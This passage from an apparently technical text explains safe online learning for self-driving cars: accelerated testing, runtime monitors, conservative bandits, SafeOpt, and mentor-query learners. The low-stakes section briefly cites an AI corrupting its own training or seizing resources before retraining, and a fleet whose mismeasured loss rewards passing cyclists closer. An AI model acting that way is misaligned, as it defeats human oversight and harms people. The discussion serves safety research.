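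Liu and Feng's theorem concerns training. Engineers train a neural network by following the gradient of its average score, which they estimate from a sample of data. Suppose uneventful miles contribute nothing to the gradient on average but are individually as noisy as the dangerous ones. If a fraction 10⁻ʳ of miles is dangerous, an estimate from all the data has at least 10ʳ times the variance of one that counts only the dangerous miles, or at least a million times if one mile in a million is dangerous. The variance therefore grows in proportion to 1/frequency, much as the relative variance of a crash count does. Liu and Feng call this growth exponential, which it is in r, the logarithm of 1/frequency.

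The curse of rarity gets worse as cars improve, because a safer car produces fewer dangerous events to learn from. The earlier preprint, *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022), points out that the data must include near-misses as well as crashes, because near-misses show what the car did right.

### How much faster accelerated tests have been

Feng and colleagues avoid the problem of the 40 distant cars by changing only the few manoeuvres that matter. They first built a simulator of ordinary motorway traffic from recorded driving in Michigan. Once a second, every simulated car picks one of 33 manoeuvres with the frequencies found in the data. The accelerated version adds three steps:

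1. For each manoeuvre of each nearby car, multiply its natural frequency by the estimated chance that it would lead to a crash with the car under test. The result is its criticality.
2. Find the car with the highest total criticality. If that total is above a threshold, draw the car's manoeuvre from a mixture of the natural frequencies and the criticalities. All other cars behave naturally.
3. Weight any crash by the likelihood ratio of the altered manoeuvres.

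The estimated chance of a crash in step 1 comes from a surrogate, a simple model that stands in for the car under test, whose software testers may not be able to inspect. The method altered fewer than 2% of nearby cars' manoeuvres. Feng and colleagues tried it on two simulated cars, one driven by standard traffic models and the other by a policy trained with reinforcement learning. Each test covered 400 metres, and they kept running tests until they knew the crash rate to within about 30%.

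| Car under test | Average distance between crashes | Ordinary tests needed | Accelerated tests needed | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard traffic models | 513,000 miles | 43.9 million | 87,400 | about 500 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.54 million miles | 141 million | 23,200 | about 6,000 |

The second car crashed in 4.6% of accelerated tests. After weighting, the rates for five types of crash matched those from ordinary simulation to within the stated precision. The second row is more convincing because the surrogate used the same traffic models as the first car.

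The speed-up is uncertain. When Feng and colleagues repeated the second car's tests ten times, the average number of tests needed fell to between 2,270 and 9,400, depending on how they mixed the frequencies in step 2. That puts the speed-up between 15,000 and 62,000. The results may vary this way because a run looks more precise than it is until it happens to draw a crash with a large weight.

These results also cover crashes of every severity, which human drivers have about once in 479,000 motorway miles. Fatal crashes are roughly 200 times rarer. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues later trained the surrounding traffic to drive dangerously by deleting uneventful moments from its training data. They reported that this made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster, and they tried the method with a real automated car on test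 tracks, using augmented reality to add the other traffic.

### What the simulator and the proposal have to get right

In the pedestrian example, the crash rate of 10⁻⁸ came from the three frequencies that the engineers put in. These frequencies are much easier to measure on the road than the crash rate, because a condition that occurs on one mile in 1,000 occurs about 1,000 times in a million miles. But the errors multiply, so if each true frequency is 26% higher than its estimate, the true crash rate is twice the reported one.

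Independence is the riskier assumption. Low sun and pedestrians may both be common at the end of the school day. If they coincide on one mile in 10,000 instead of one in a million, the true crash rate is 100 times the reported one. Simulating more miles doesn't reveal this error, because every mile uses the same wrong frequencies.

The simulator must also reproduce how the car detects objects, plans its movements and brakes. Engineers can check part of this by predicting how many common events, such as airbag crashes, will happen in a year and comparing the prediction with the number on real roads. A simulator that passes this check may still be wrong about fatal crashes, which can have different causes. The simulator that Feng and colleagues built used data from dry motorways in daylight, so its crash rates don't apply to a wet city street at night. It also assumed that the cars' manoeuvres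 within each second are independent of one another.

The proposal distribution has to give every kind of crash a reasonable chance of appearing. Suppose lorries shedding their loads cause another five fatal crashes per 100 million miles, and the engineers left that event at its natural frequency. It has a one-in-20,000 chance of appearing in 1,000 simulated miles. The engineers will almost certainly report a rate of 10⁻⁸ per mile with a standard error of 8%, even though the true rate is six times as high. The mixture in step 2 of the accelerated method guards against errors in the surrogate's estimates of which manoeuvres are dangerous, but it doesn't help with events that are missing from the simulator.

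Fast tests are especially useful after a software update, when much of the road record no longer applies. Feng and colleagues used 500 processor cores to test the second car, which took about 65 hours with ordinary simulation and between 4 and 17 seconds with the accelerated tests. Engineers could rerun the accelerated tests for every release. They would also have to check the surrogate each time, because one fitted to the old software may direct the simulated traffic at weaknesses that the update has fixed.

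## Limiting the harm of any single decision

Accelerated tests can reveal only the failures that the simulator includes. Engineers can guard against other failures by limiting how much harm one decision can do, which reduces the loss range B in the real system.

In 2021 Christiano proposed working first on settings where this limit already holds. He called a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, and care only about average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. A situation is not low-stakes if an AI system could corrupt its own training or seize resources from people before anyone retrains it.

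### The low-stakes condition

Christiano's formal version uses utility, a score for how well things turn out, in place of loss.

- U_t(y) is the expected utility, counting the whole future, if the system outputs y in round t and then does what people intend in every later round.
- ρ is the largest difference that the choice of y can make to U_t in any round.
- k is the delay. The system decides in round t + k after training on the data up to round t.

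The goal is a total utility that falls short of an aligned model's by at most a constant times ρk√T. An aligned model here is one that does what people intend in every round.

ρ plays the part of B but covers more, because U_t includes every later consequence of a decision. The wrong turn into the ditch, for example, makes ρ about as large as T, so traps of that kind violate the low-stakes condition.

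Suppose each of 100 million rounds is worth one unit, for a total of 100 million units. With a constant factor of 1, the permitted gap is as follows.

| Largest harm from one decision (ρ) | Rounds before retraining catches up (k) | Permitted gap, as a multiple of everything at stake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.0001 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 1 | 7 million | 700 |

In the second row, the system may lose a tenth of the total, which might be tolerable. In the third row, one decision can destroy the value of a thousand ordinary ones, and the guarantee is vacuous.

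The last row describes a fleet that drives a million miles a day, makes one decision per mile and gets new software once a week. The delay k counts the decisions made by every car running the software, so it is 7 million even though no single car drives far in a week. To bring k down to 1,000, the engineers would have to update the fleet's software about every 86 seconds.

The goal permits k√T worst-case decisions, or 10 million with k = 1,000. As with Hedge's bound, this number doesn't depend on how bad each decision is, so lowering ρ helps only if each bad decision really does less harm.

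### Which parts of the argument are proved

Christiano argued that in a low-stakes setting, it is enough to train the system on a good objective. He set k = 1 and first assumed that engineers can compute U_t exactly. Here y*_t is the aligned output in round t, and y_t is the actual output.

1. A system that is aligned in every round gets U_1(y*_1). The real system ends with U_T(y_T).
2. U_t already assumes aligned behaviour from round t + 1 onwards. So U_{t+1}(y*_{t+1}) equals U_t(y_t), on average over chance events.
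3. The gap between the two systems is therefore the sum over all rounds of U_t(y*_t) − U_t(y_t), because the other terms cancel.
4. Each term compares two outputs in a single round and is at most ρ. This is ordinary online learning with loss range ρ.
5. The engineers update the system by gradient descent after every round. If the losses are convex and the aligned model is a fixed comparator, the regret is O(ρ√T).

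Steps 1 to 4 follow from the definitions. Step 5 is the known theorem on online gradient descent, which assumes convex losses and a fixed model to compare against. Neural networks don't have convex losses, and Christiano's aligned model isn't fixed, because he defines it as one that can compete with the current system, which keeps changing.

For neural networks, the bound is a conjecture, so an assessor can't use it as a guarantee. Christiano believes it mainly because gradient descent's failure to find the best network would hurt aligned and unaligned systems alike, so he would compare the system with the best model that training can find. He added that any satisfactory alignment method already has to explain why an aligned model isn't much harder to find than an unaligned one. He thought the experiments he knew of broadly agreed with this picture, and was prepared to revise his view if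 new ones did not.

Christiano also expected longer delays to work much like k = 1. For convex losses and a fixed comparator, one can prove this by running k separate learners in turn, so that each decides every k-th round and gets the result of its last decision before its next one. Each learner faces T/k rounds, so the total regret is of order k × ρ√(T/k) = ρ√(kT), which is better than the goal. With ρ = 1 and k = 1,000, the gap is about 0.3% of the total at stake instead of 10%. With ρ = 1,000, it is still about three times that total.

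Nobody can compute U_t exactly, because the effects of a decision may take years to appear. Christiano expected to settle for doing as well as the aligned model according to our best estimates, rather than on every possible sequence of events. This gives up what made regret bounds attractive, which is that they hold for every sequence.

### Small harms that add up

A system can do harm even when each of its decisions is low-stakes. Christiano imagined a world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of days of tiny steps. If people there couldn't understand what AI systems were doing, the systems could still do enormous damage gradually.

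Suppose a self-driving fleet learns to pass cyclists slightly closer than human drivers do, which saves a few seconds each time. No single pass does much harm. If the loss counts only travel time and collisions, each pass looks like an improvement, so retraining reinforces the behavior. After some years, fewer people dare to cycle. Faster retraining can't correct this, because the harm never appears in the data. Christiano chose the low-stakes condition to separate the problem of choosing what to measure from the problem of catastrophes.

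### Fallback controllers and monitors

Ordinary driving is high-stakes because one decision can kill. The standard way to lower the stakes is the Simplex architecture, which has three components, as *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes. A high-performance controller, often a learned one, drives the car but has no safety guarantee. A simple safe controller handles dangerous situations. A monitor switches control between the two. Engineers first used this design to test new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update controllers while the systems were running. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends it as a complement to testing and verification, particularly where nobody can fully verify a realistic learned system.

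The monitor has to switch to the safe controller while the system is in a state from which that controller can still recover. Control engineers call the set of such states the controller's region of attraction. A car at 30 metres per second (67 mph) that needs half a second to react travels 15 metres before braking. If it then brakes at 6 metres per second squared, it travels another 75 metres before stopping, so the monitor must detect a stopped lorry at least 90 metres ahead. Switching slightly late can still reduce the harm a great deal. If the monitor detects the lorry at 80 metres, the car hits it at about 25 mph, with 13% of its original kinetic energy.

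On a wet road that halves the braking force, the car needs 165 metres to stop. A monitor with a fixed limit of 90 metres would let it hit the lorry at about 47 mph. A fixed limit of 165 metres would be safe on both roads, but on a dry one the safe controller would keep interrupting unnecessarily. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) note in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* that how much freedom a Simplex system can give its learned controller depends on how tightly engineers have certified the safe controller's region. Their method, for mobile robots, works out the region during operation to suit the current conditions and can switch between several safe controllers. In their tests, the robot stayed safe when they injected faults.

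According to *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026), existing methods check a car's planned manoeuvre before the car carries it out. They check the risk of a collision, the space that other road users could reach, the edges of the road and whether a fallback manoeuvre would remain possible. The last check matters most for a regret bound, because a car that always has a fallback available stays away from traps.

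If the car itself has a fault, such as a blocked camera or a failing computer, the fallback is a minimal-risk stop, in which the car halts in the least dangerous place it can reach. The monitor has to detect the fault while enough sensing, steering and power remain to complete the stop. If pulling over takes ten seconds, the backup systems must work for that long. A stop can also cause a crash, for instance when the only place the car can reach is a live motorway lane, so B can't be smaller than the loss from the fallback's worst outcome.

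A monitor can also let the learner learn from fatal choices while preventing most of the crashes. In the example with 1,024 policies that split evenly, a car had five fatal crashes on average before it could identify the safe policy. Suppose a monitor stops 999 of every 1,000 fatal choices, whichever policy makes them, and the learner counts each intervention as a crash. The car still makes five fatal choices on average, but the expected number of fatal crashes falls to 0.005.

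This improvement requires the monitor's misses to be unrelated to the policies' mistakes. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) points out that copies of a component can share design faults, which are common in learned components, and recommends backups that use different algorithms or sensors. If the monitor uses the same camera as the learner, both may miss a pedestrian in dark clothing. If the monitor misses half of the learner's fatal mistakes for reasons like this, the expected number of deaths is 2.5.

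If the monitor can miss something, Hedge's worst-case bound doesn't improve, because a loss of B is still possible in every round. An engineer can use a smaller B in the bound only after showing that the fallback works every time.

### Clipping the loss does not clip the harm

It is much easier to lower B on paper by clipping the loss, which means recording any loss above some cap as equal to the cap. The theorem then holds with the cap in place of B, but the regret it bounds is calculated from the manufacturer's clipped losses. Range-adaptive algorithms clip losses only in their weight updates, so their regret is still calculated from the actual losses.

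Suppose a car chooses between two policies over 100 million miles. A fatal crash has a loss of 10 million units, and the manufacturer clips losses at 100.

| | Careful policy | Brisk policy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss per mile | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Fatal crashes in 100 million miles | 1 | 10 |
| True total loss | 30 million | 110 million |
| Clipped total loss | about 20 million | about 10 million |

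Clipping makes the brisk policy the comparator. With B = 100, Hedge's clipped regret is at most about 589,000 units, which looks small compared with the loss from a single death. To stay within that bound, the learner must follow the brisk policy on at least 94% of the miles. It has about 9.5 fatal crashes, compared with one under the careful policy.

The theorem is still true, but it covers only part of the loss:

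true total = clipped total + everything above the cap.

It limits the first term on the right but not the second. If a speed limiter keeps every collision below 20 mph, the real losses are smaller and the manufacturer can use a smaller B. An assessor should ask what physical mechanism enforces any cap in a proof.

### Staying close to a trusted default

Instead of relying on a separate monitor, one can build a limit into the learning algorithm. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagined a company that wants to try new versions of its website but can't afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue at any point. The current website is the default action. The learner collects rewards instead of losses, and after every round it must satisfy

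learner's total reward so far ≥ (1 − α) × default's total reward so far,

with α = 0.1 for this company.

Conservative UCB keeps a budget that records how far the learner's total reward is above this minimum. Suppose the default earns 0.5 per round and the minimum is 0.45 per round. Each round of the default adds 0.05 to the budget, and a new action that earns nothing uses up 0.45, so nine rounds of the default offset one failed trial. Before each round, the algorithm makes a pessimistic estimate of the reward from the action that ordinary UCB would take. If that reward would keep the budget at zero or above, it takes the action. Otherwise it takes the default.

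With probability at least 1 − δ, the constraint holds after every round, and the regret is of order

√(KTL) + KL/(αμ₀),

where K is the number of alternatives, μ₀ is the default's average reward and L is a logarithmic factor. The first term is what UCB pays without any constraint, so the second is the price of caution. Wu and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. The guarantee assumes that each action has a fixed average reward between 0 and 1, with light-tailed noise around it. If an adversary can choose the rewards of the new actions, the price in their analysis rises to KL²/(αμ₀)².

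This constraint applies to a running total, so good rounds can again offset a terrible one. For example, if we score a mile of driving as 0 when there is a fatal crash and 1 otherwise, the constraint with α = 0.1 allows a fatal crash on every tenth mile.

A tolerance of about one extra fatal crash in 100 million miles requires α = 10⁻⁸, which keeps the car almost exactly as safe as its default but lets the algorithm learn almost nothing. The algorithm starts with no data on a new policy, so its pessimistic estimate is 0, as if the trial were certain to kill someone. It must therefore drive 100 million miles with the default before it can try a new policy for a single mile. With five alternatives and δ = 0.01, the estimate for one new policy stays at 0 for about its first 34 trials, which take 3.4 billion miles.

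The method also requires a measure of how good the default is, either known in advance or estimated along the way. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) argues that a company usually has plenty of data on its existing strategy. For a car, the default might be an older software release with a long road record, so the limits on what can be inferred from past miles apply here too.

When actions have lasting effects, the constraint is harder to state. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) considers one that compares the average long-run performance of the chosen policies with that of the default. A learner can satisfy this constraint and still do badly on the trajectories it actually follows. No learner can guarantee the stronger requirement of never doing worse than the default.

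Caution adds much less regret under full information. *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) presents COMPASS-Hedge, an algorithm that stays close to a trusted baseline and moves away only as evidence against it builds up. Its regret is of order (log T)² against the baseline and, up to a factor of (log T)², √(T log N) against the best expert. These bounds are for losses between 0 and 1, so they must be multiplied by B when losses can be as large as B. Over 100 million rounds (log T)² is about 339, so the baseline guarantee, which the paper describes as near-constant, permits hundreds of extra fatal crashes if its constant factor is near 1. The environment may react to what the learner does, but Hu and colleagues have to assume that these reactions change the average losses by no more than about √T in total.

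### Expanding a known safe set

A stricter kind of algorithm keeps every trial above a safety threshold. The best-known is SafeOpt, which Sui, Gotovos and colleagues introduced in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2015). One of their applications was choosing patterns of electrical stimulation for patients with spinal cord injuries, where a bad trial could cause pain.

SafeOpt starts from a seed set of actions already known to be safe and gradually expands it. It needs a Lipschitz constant, which is an upper limit on how fast the outcome can change as the action changes. Suppose a car is learning how fast it can take a bend while staying at least 0.3 metres from the edge of the lane. The engineers know that its distance from the edge shrinks by at most 0.1 metres for each extra mile per hour.

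1. The seed set contains one speed, 20 mph. The car drives the bend at that speed, and after allowing for measurement error, the margin is at least 1 metre.
2. The margin can fall by another 0.7 metres before it reaches the limit, so every speed up to 27 mph is safe.
3. The car tries 27 mph and finds a margin of at least 0.7 metres, which makes speeds up to 31 mph safe.
4. It continues until no new speed qualifies.

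With probability at least 1 − δ, every trial is safe, and after enough trials the algorithm finds an action within ε of the best one it can reach safely. Halving ε takes at least four times as many trials.

SafeOpt may be unable to reach a better action. If the suspension shakes dangerously between 35 and 40 mph but is fine at 45, SafeOpt never gets to 45. The car then does slightly worse in every round than a driver who takes the bend at 45 mph, so its regret grows in proportion to T.

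The guarantee also fails if the Lipschitz constant is wrong. If the margin can actually shrink by 0.3 metres for each extra mile per hour, then at 27 mph the car could be 1.1 metres outside its lane on its second trial. The algorithm can't safely learn this constant from its own trials, because it needs the constant to keep those trials safe.

SafeOpt also needs an upper bound on the unknown function's RKHS norm, a measure of how complicated the function is, and this input is even harder to check. The algorithm estimates the function with a Gaussian process, a statistical model, and uses the bound to set the width of its error margins. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) found in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that the theoretical margins are often so wide that the algorithm can't explore. To their knowledge, every existing implementation had replaced these margins with a rule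 of thumb, such as two standard deviations, so the safety proof no longer applied.

They ran SafeOpt under that rule 10,000 times on an artificial function, and 2,862 of the runs tried at least one unsafe action. The test was fairly easy, with a suitable model and a correct Lipschitz constant. Better margins now keep the proof valid and still let the algorithm explore, but computing them also requires the bound on the norm. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) wrote in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, a later summary for control engineers, that engineers currently have no reliable way to derive that bound from what they know about a machine.

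Their alternative, LoSBO, needs only a known Lipschitz constant and a known limit on measurement error to be safe. Engineers can sometimes derive both from physics, which gives an assessor a derivation to check. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) instead uses a data-based estimate of the norm that is meant to be too high, so the safety of each trial depends on that estimate.

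The same idea extends to decisions with lasting effects. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) start from a cautious policy trained on old data or in a simulator. Their algorithm, SOOPER, follows a new policy while the harm so far plus a pessimistic forecast of future harm stays below a limit. When the sum reaches the limit, the cautious policy takes over, much as the safe controller does in a Simplex system.

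With probability at least 1 − δ, SOOPER stays within the budget in every episode, and Wendl and colleagues also bound its total regret. Their proof assumes that the cautious policy is safe, that the forecasting model's error margins are correct, and that the engineers know Lipschitz constants and a norm bound like SafeOpt's.

The budget limits expected cost, so it can permit a small enough chance of a fatal crash. The formula also discounts later costs. With ten decisions a second and a discount of 1% per decision, a crash 100 seconds into the drive counts for less than 0.005% of its undiscounted cost. An assessor should therefore check the discount as well as the budget.

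### Learning under unknown constraints

*Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (Sridharan and Yoo, 2024) combines a safety limit in every round with the adversarial losses of the earlier chapters. The learner doesn't know the limit, but after each action it gets a noisy measurement of how close the action came to the limit. The learner's regret is measured against the best action that would have been safe in every round.

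In each round, the algorithm lists every limit that fits the measurements so far. It then works out an optimistic set of actions, which are safe under at least one of these limits, and a pessimistic set, which are safe under all of them. An ordinary online learner recommends an action from the optimistic set, and the algorithm converts it into one from the pessimistic set.

Suppose an action consists of a steering force and a braking force, and an unknown linear limit describes how much grip the road offers. The engineers can vouch for all manoeuvres up to size b. If the learner recommends a harder one, the car keeps the same mix of steering and braking but scales both down until every possible limit allows it. For linear losses and a limit of this kind with d dimensions, the regret is of order

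(d/b)√T log(T/(dδ)),

and with probability at least 1 − 3δ, every action is safe. The bound doubles if the engineers can vouch only for manoeuvres half as large.

This kind of guarantee can make B small without hiding any harm, because the constraint covers crashes and the losses only have to cover delay and discomfort. But the safety guarantee can fail with probability up to 3δ, which is 3% when δ = 0.01. Reducing δ increases regret only slightly. *The Good, the Bad, and the Sampled* (2025) treats a related problem, in which a learner classifies cases and must run a test whenever a baseline policy would. The learner's regret depends on δ through √log(T/δ). Over 100 million rounds, reducing δ from 1% to one in a billion raises that factor by only 30%. However, a smaller δ protects only against bad luck in the data, not against wrong assumptions about the constraint.

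An assessor should also check whether the constraint holds in every round or only in total. Many papers on "long-term constraints" limit only the sum of the constraint values over all rounds. A car could stay a metre inside the limit on each of three miles, go three metres over it on the fourth, and still satisfy such a constraint. Sridharan and Yoo show that this weaker constraint is much easier to satisfy, because the learner can play directly from the optimistic set.

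A learner that must stay safe in every round needs a starting set of safe actions from which it can discover more. Sridharan and Yoo give an example in which the only action known to be safe is to do nothing. Doing nothing provides no information about the limit, so the pessimistic set never grows and the regret increases in proportion to T. Similarly, a car for which staying parked is the only action known to be safe will never learn to pull out by itself, although a mentor who knows another safe action could get it started.

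## Letting the learner ask for help or decline to act

In his 2014 exchange with Eliezer Yudkowsky, Jacob Steinhardt suggested letting a learner ask its programmer when it doesn't know which action is safe. The learner would have an extra action, "query programmer", with a small fixed loss such as 0.001. While the learner is uncertain, asking has a lower expected loss than risking a mistake. Once it is confident, the small losses from repeated queries add up and make acting without asking the better choice. Steinhardt offered this only as a sketch, and noted that someone would still have to bound the regret of the other actions.

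The simplest version adds a policy that always asks for help to the 1,000 driving policies that Hedge chooses from. Suppose the programmer's answers are always safe and a fatal crash has a loss of 10 million. Asking on each of 100 million miles gives a total loss of 100,000, or a hundredth of a crash, so the new policy is an excellent comparator. But the small-loss bound still permits about seven fatal crashes. Hedge starts by following the asking policy on one mile in 1,001, and until some policy crashes, the losses do almost nothing to raise that fraction.

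The penalty for asking a question also determines how much risk the learner should take. With a penalty of 0.001 per question, a perfectly informed car should act alone only if its chance of a fatal crash is below one in 10 billion per mile. That is a hundredth of the human rate, so a car as safe as a human driver would ask on every mile. With a penalty of 1, the threshold rises to ten times the human rate.

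To make the idea work, later researchers needed a way for the learner to recognise when to ask for help, and a limit on the harm it can do when it doesn't ask.

### Multiplying the chances of survival

The model in Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2025), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, has both. In each round the learner sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it the action that the mentor's own policy would take. An action's payoff is the probability that it avoids catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened before. Multiplying the payoffs of all T rounds gives the chance of getting through the whole game, and

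regret = (the mentor's product of payoffs) − (the learner's product of payoffs).

The learner never sees a payoff, so the mentor's answers are its only feedback. In driving, for example, people can see whether a crash happened but not how likely it was.

Suppose the mentor has a one-in-a-billion chance of a fatal crash per mile, and the learner a one-in-100-million chance. The average gap is only nine billionths per mile, but over 100 million miles the mentor has a 90% chance of avoiding any fatal crash and the learner only 37%, so the regret is about 0.54. Making the average regret shrink to zero is therefore too weak a goal here, and Plaut and colleagues want the total regret to go to zero as T grows.

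The chance of a catastrophe can be lower over a longer game, even though it can only build up as the car drives, because the learner knows the planned length T in advance. When T is larger, the learner sets a stricter standard for acting alone from the first round and asks more questions in total.

The product of payoffs is a poor measure for a large fleet. A mentor who drives as safely as the average person has about five chances in a trillion of covering 2.6 billion miles without a fatal crash. The learner's regret can't exceed that probability, even if it kills someone on the first mile. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their bound becomes trivial with such a mentor, and they think high-stakes systems should have one who is almost always safe. For a fleet, an assessor can use their second theorem, which gives the same bound for the sum of the differences in payoff. That sum is roughly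 the expected number of catastrophes beyond those the mentor would cause.

To decide when to ask, the learner has to judge how well an old answer applies to a new situation. Plaut and colleagues describe each situation by n numbers. They assume that if the learner copies the action the mentor took in another situation, its chance of avoiding catastrophe is lower than the mentor's by at most a constant L times the distance between the two situations. They call this assumption local generalization.

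### Why a few questions are not enough

Even under this assumption, a learner that rarely asks can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. To prove this, Plaut and colleagues describe each situation by a number between 0 and 1 and divide that range into equal sections. In each section, either of two actions may be the safe one, and the learner can't infer which from the mentor's answers in other sections. The wrong action is harmless at the edges of a section and most dangerous in the middle, though local generalization limits how dangerous it can be there.

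Take L = 1, 100 million rounds, a million sections and 10,000 questions.

1. The questions reach at most 1% of the sections. In the others the learner has to guess, and it guesses wrong in about half of them.
2. A wrong action has at most a one-in-two-million chance of causing a catastrophe, and one in four million on average.
3. The learner takes about 50 million wrong actions, so its small risks add up to about 12.
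4. Its chance of getting through all the rounds is e^−12, or a few in a million. The mentor gets through with certainty.

The number of sections must be between the number of questions and the number of rounds. With too few sections, the learner could ask once in each, and with one section per round, the wrong actions would be so mild that the learner would survive with probability at least 0.6. If the share of rounds with a question shrinks to zero as T grows, a suitable number always exists. A learner must therefore ask in a share of rounds that never shrinks to zero, or accept near-certain catastrophe in the worst case. This is true even if the learner knows L and every future situation in advance.

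### When the mentor's policy is learnable

The mentor in that construction follows a policy with no pattern. Plaut and colleagues get a positive result by assuming that the mentor's policy belongs to a class that the learner knows and that is simple enough for ordinary online learning. Either of two conditions is sufficient.

The first is that the class has a finite Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best deterministic learner when one policy in the class is always right. The dimension is 10 for the 1,024 policies that split evenly on every dangerous mile, and infinite for the policies that each brake at a different distance from an obstacle.

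The second condition also allows those braking policies. It requires a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of situations for which the class contains a policy for every combination of the two actions. Here it is 1, because no policy brakes for an obstacle at 30 metres but drives on at 20. The situations must also be smooth, meaning that the adversary chooses only a probability distribution over them, and no situation can be more than 1/σ times as likely as under a uniform distribution. This prevents the adversary from repeatedly placing the obstacle in the exact middle of an ever smaller range.

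The algorithm combines Hedge with a test for unfamiliar situations. In each round:

1. With a small probability, the learner asks the mentor at random. Every policy that disagrees with the answer gets a loss of 1, and Hedge updates its weights.
2. In the other rounds, it draws a policy from the current weights and looks at the action that policy proposes.
3. It finds the most similar earlier situation on record in which the mentor chose the same action. If even that one is too different, it asks the mentor and stores the answer.
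4. Otherwise it takes the proposed action.

If the class is infinite, Hedge runs on a finite list of policies that approximates it.

The proof bounds total regret by multiplying the number of mistakes by the regret from each. A mistake is a round in which the learner's action differs from the mentor's. Up to logarithmic factors, Hedge keeps the number of mistakes to about T^(1/(2n+1)). Step 3 keeps the regret from each to about T^(−2/(2n+1)), because the mentor has taken the same action in nearly the same situation. Total regret therefore falls like T^(−1/(2n+1)). The number of questions grows like T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), so the learner asks in a shrinking share of the rounds.

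A mentor overcomes the problem of the loss range by making a mistake unlikely to cause a catastrophe, though a catastrophe can still be arbitrarily bad.

A follow-up paper, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), replaces Hedge with any learner that does well in the ordinary setting. The resulting algorithm's regret falls like T^(−1/(2n+2)), and the number of questions it asks grows like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Both papers leave out constant factors. For 100 million rounds, the table sets those factors, the Littlestone dimension, the distance between the two most different situations and L all to 1.

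| Numbers describing a situation (n) | First paper: extra catastrophes | First paper: rounds with a question | Follow-up: extra catastrophes | Follow-up: rounds with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 90% | 0.18 | 2% |
| 2 | 0.46 | no useful limit | 0.86 | 9% |
| 10 | 7.7 | no useful limit | 8.0 | 87% |

When the input consists of ten numbers, the follow-up's bound doesn't fall below 0.1 extra catastrophes until T reaches about 10⁷¹. Describing a street scene takes far more than ten numbers, so both bounds guarantee almost nothing in practice for a car, although the algorithm may do much better than its worst case. The theorems do establish that a learner can ask for help less and less often and still have a total risk that approaches the mentor's.

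### Earning reward when mistakes are permanent

Avoiding catastrophe does not ensure high reward, since a car can avoid every catastrophe by never leaving the garage. The first paper left open whether a learner could achieve both in a world with irreversible actions and no restarts, while still asking for help less and less often. The follow-up proves that it can.

Here Plaut and colleagues compare the learner's total reward with what the mentor would have earned by starting from the same point and following its own path. As with policy regret, every later round the car spends in a ditch adds to its regret.

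The proof has three parts:

1. Take any learner that does well when it sees the right answer in every round. Let it ask in about k of the T rounds, chosen at random, and learn only from those. Its bound on mistakes becomes T/k times the original bound for k rounds.
2. Add the test for unfamiliar situations, which turns a limit on mistakes into a limit on the chance of catastrophe.
3. Show that the resulting learner, without any change, also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor.

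The third part relies on the learner never seeing payoffs. The learner's behaviour can't depend on them, so the guarantee holds simultaneously for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization. Plaut and colleagues can then choose payoffs that represent the chances of moving from one state to another.

The final regret grows like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). A rough calculation gives the same exponent, because the total chance of going astray is about T^(−1/(2n+2)) and going astray can lose the learner up to T units of reward. With n = 1 and the constants again set to 1, the learner could fall about a million units short over 100 million rounds, each worth at most one unit. With n = 10, it could fall 43 million short.

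### What the mentor has to know

In "knows what it knows" learning, which Li, Littman and Walsh introduced in 2008, the learner must either give an accurate answer or admit that it doesn't know, in which case it receives the right one. The theory bounds how many times the learner can admit this and requires that, with high probability, every answer it gives is accurate.

With a finite list of policies, such a learner can ask whenever the policies that have made no mistakes so far disagree. In the game with 1,024 evenly splitting policies, it asks ten questions and never crashes, whereas a car without a mentor had five fatal crashes on average. But avoiding every crash can take many questions. When 999 policies each miss a different hazard, the learner may ask 999 times, while the halving algorithm asks nothing and crashes at most once on the same hazards. The learner also needs a mentor who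 is always right.

In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) allow the mentor to act partly at random and to be far from optimal. Their learner only tries to make events unfold as they would have with the mentor in charge. Earlier theory of imitation assumed that the world restarts, as if a driver got a new car after every crash. Cohen and colleagues wanted a result that holds without restarts.

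Their learner keeps a list of possible mentor policies and updates how credible each one is. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any credible policy gives that action, and otherwise asks the mentor. If three credible policies brake with probability 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, and otherwise drive on, the learner brakes with probability 0.8, drives on with probability 0.05, and asks with probability 0.15. Questions become rare as the credible policies come to agree.

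In a toy example, the mentor picks restaurant features for three clients, who leave if the choices stop matching their tastes. The learner started with about half a million possible policies. In 20 runs of 32,768 rounds each, it asked the mentor for help about 487 times per run on average, and no client left. A client needs a restaurant in three-eighths of the rounds, so the learner asked in about 4% of the rounds that required a choice.

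The proven limits are much weaker than this. Suppose there are 1,000 equally credible policies and five actions, and the learner is cautious enough to have at most a 1% chance of ever ruling out the mentor's true policy. The theorem then limits the sum, over all rounds, of the cubed probability of asking to about 10²⁰. A learner that asked in every round for 100 million rounds would reach a sum of 100 million, far below that limit.

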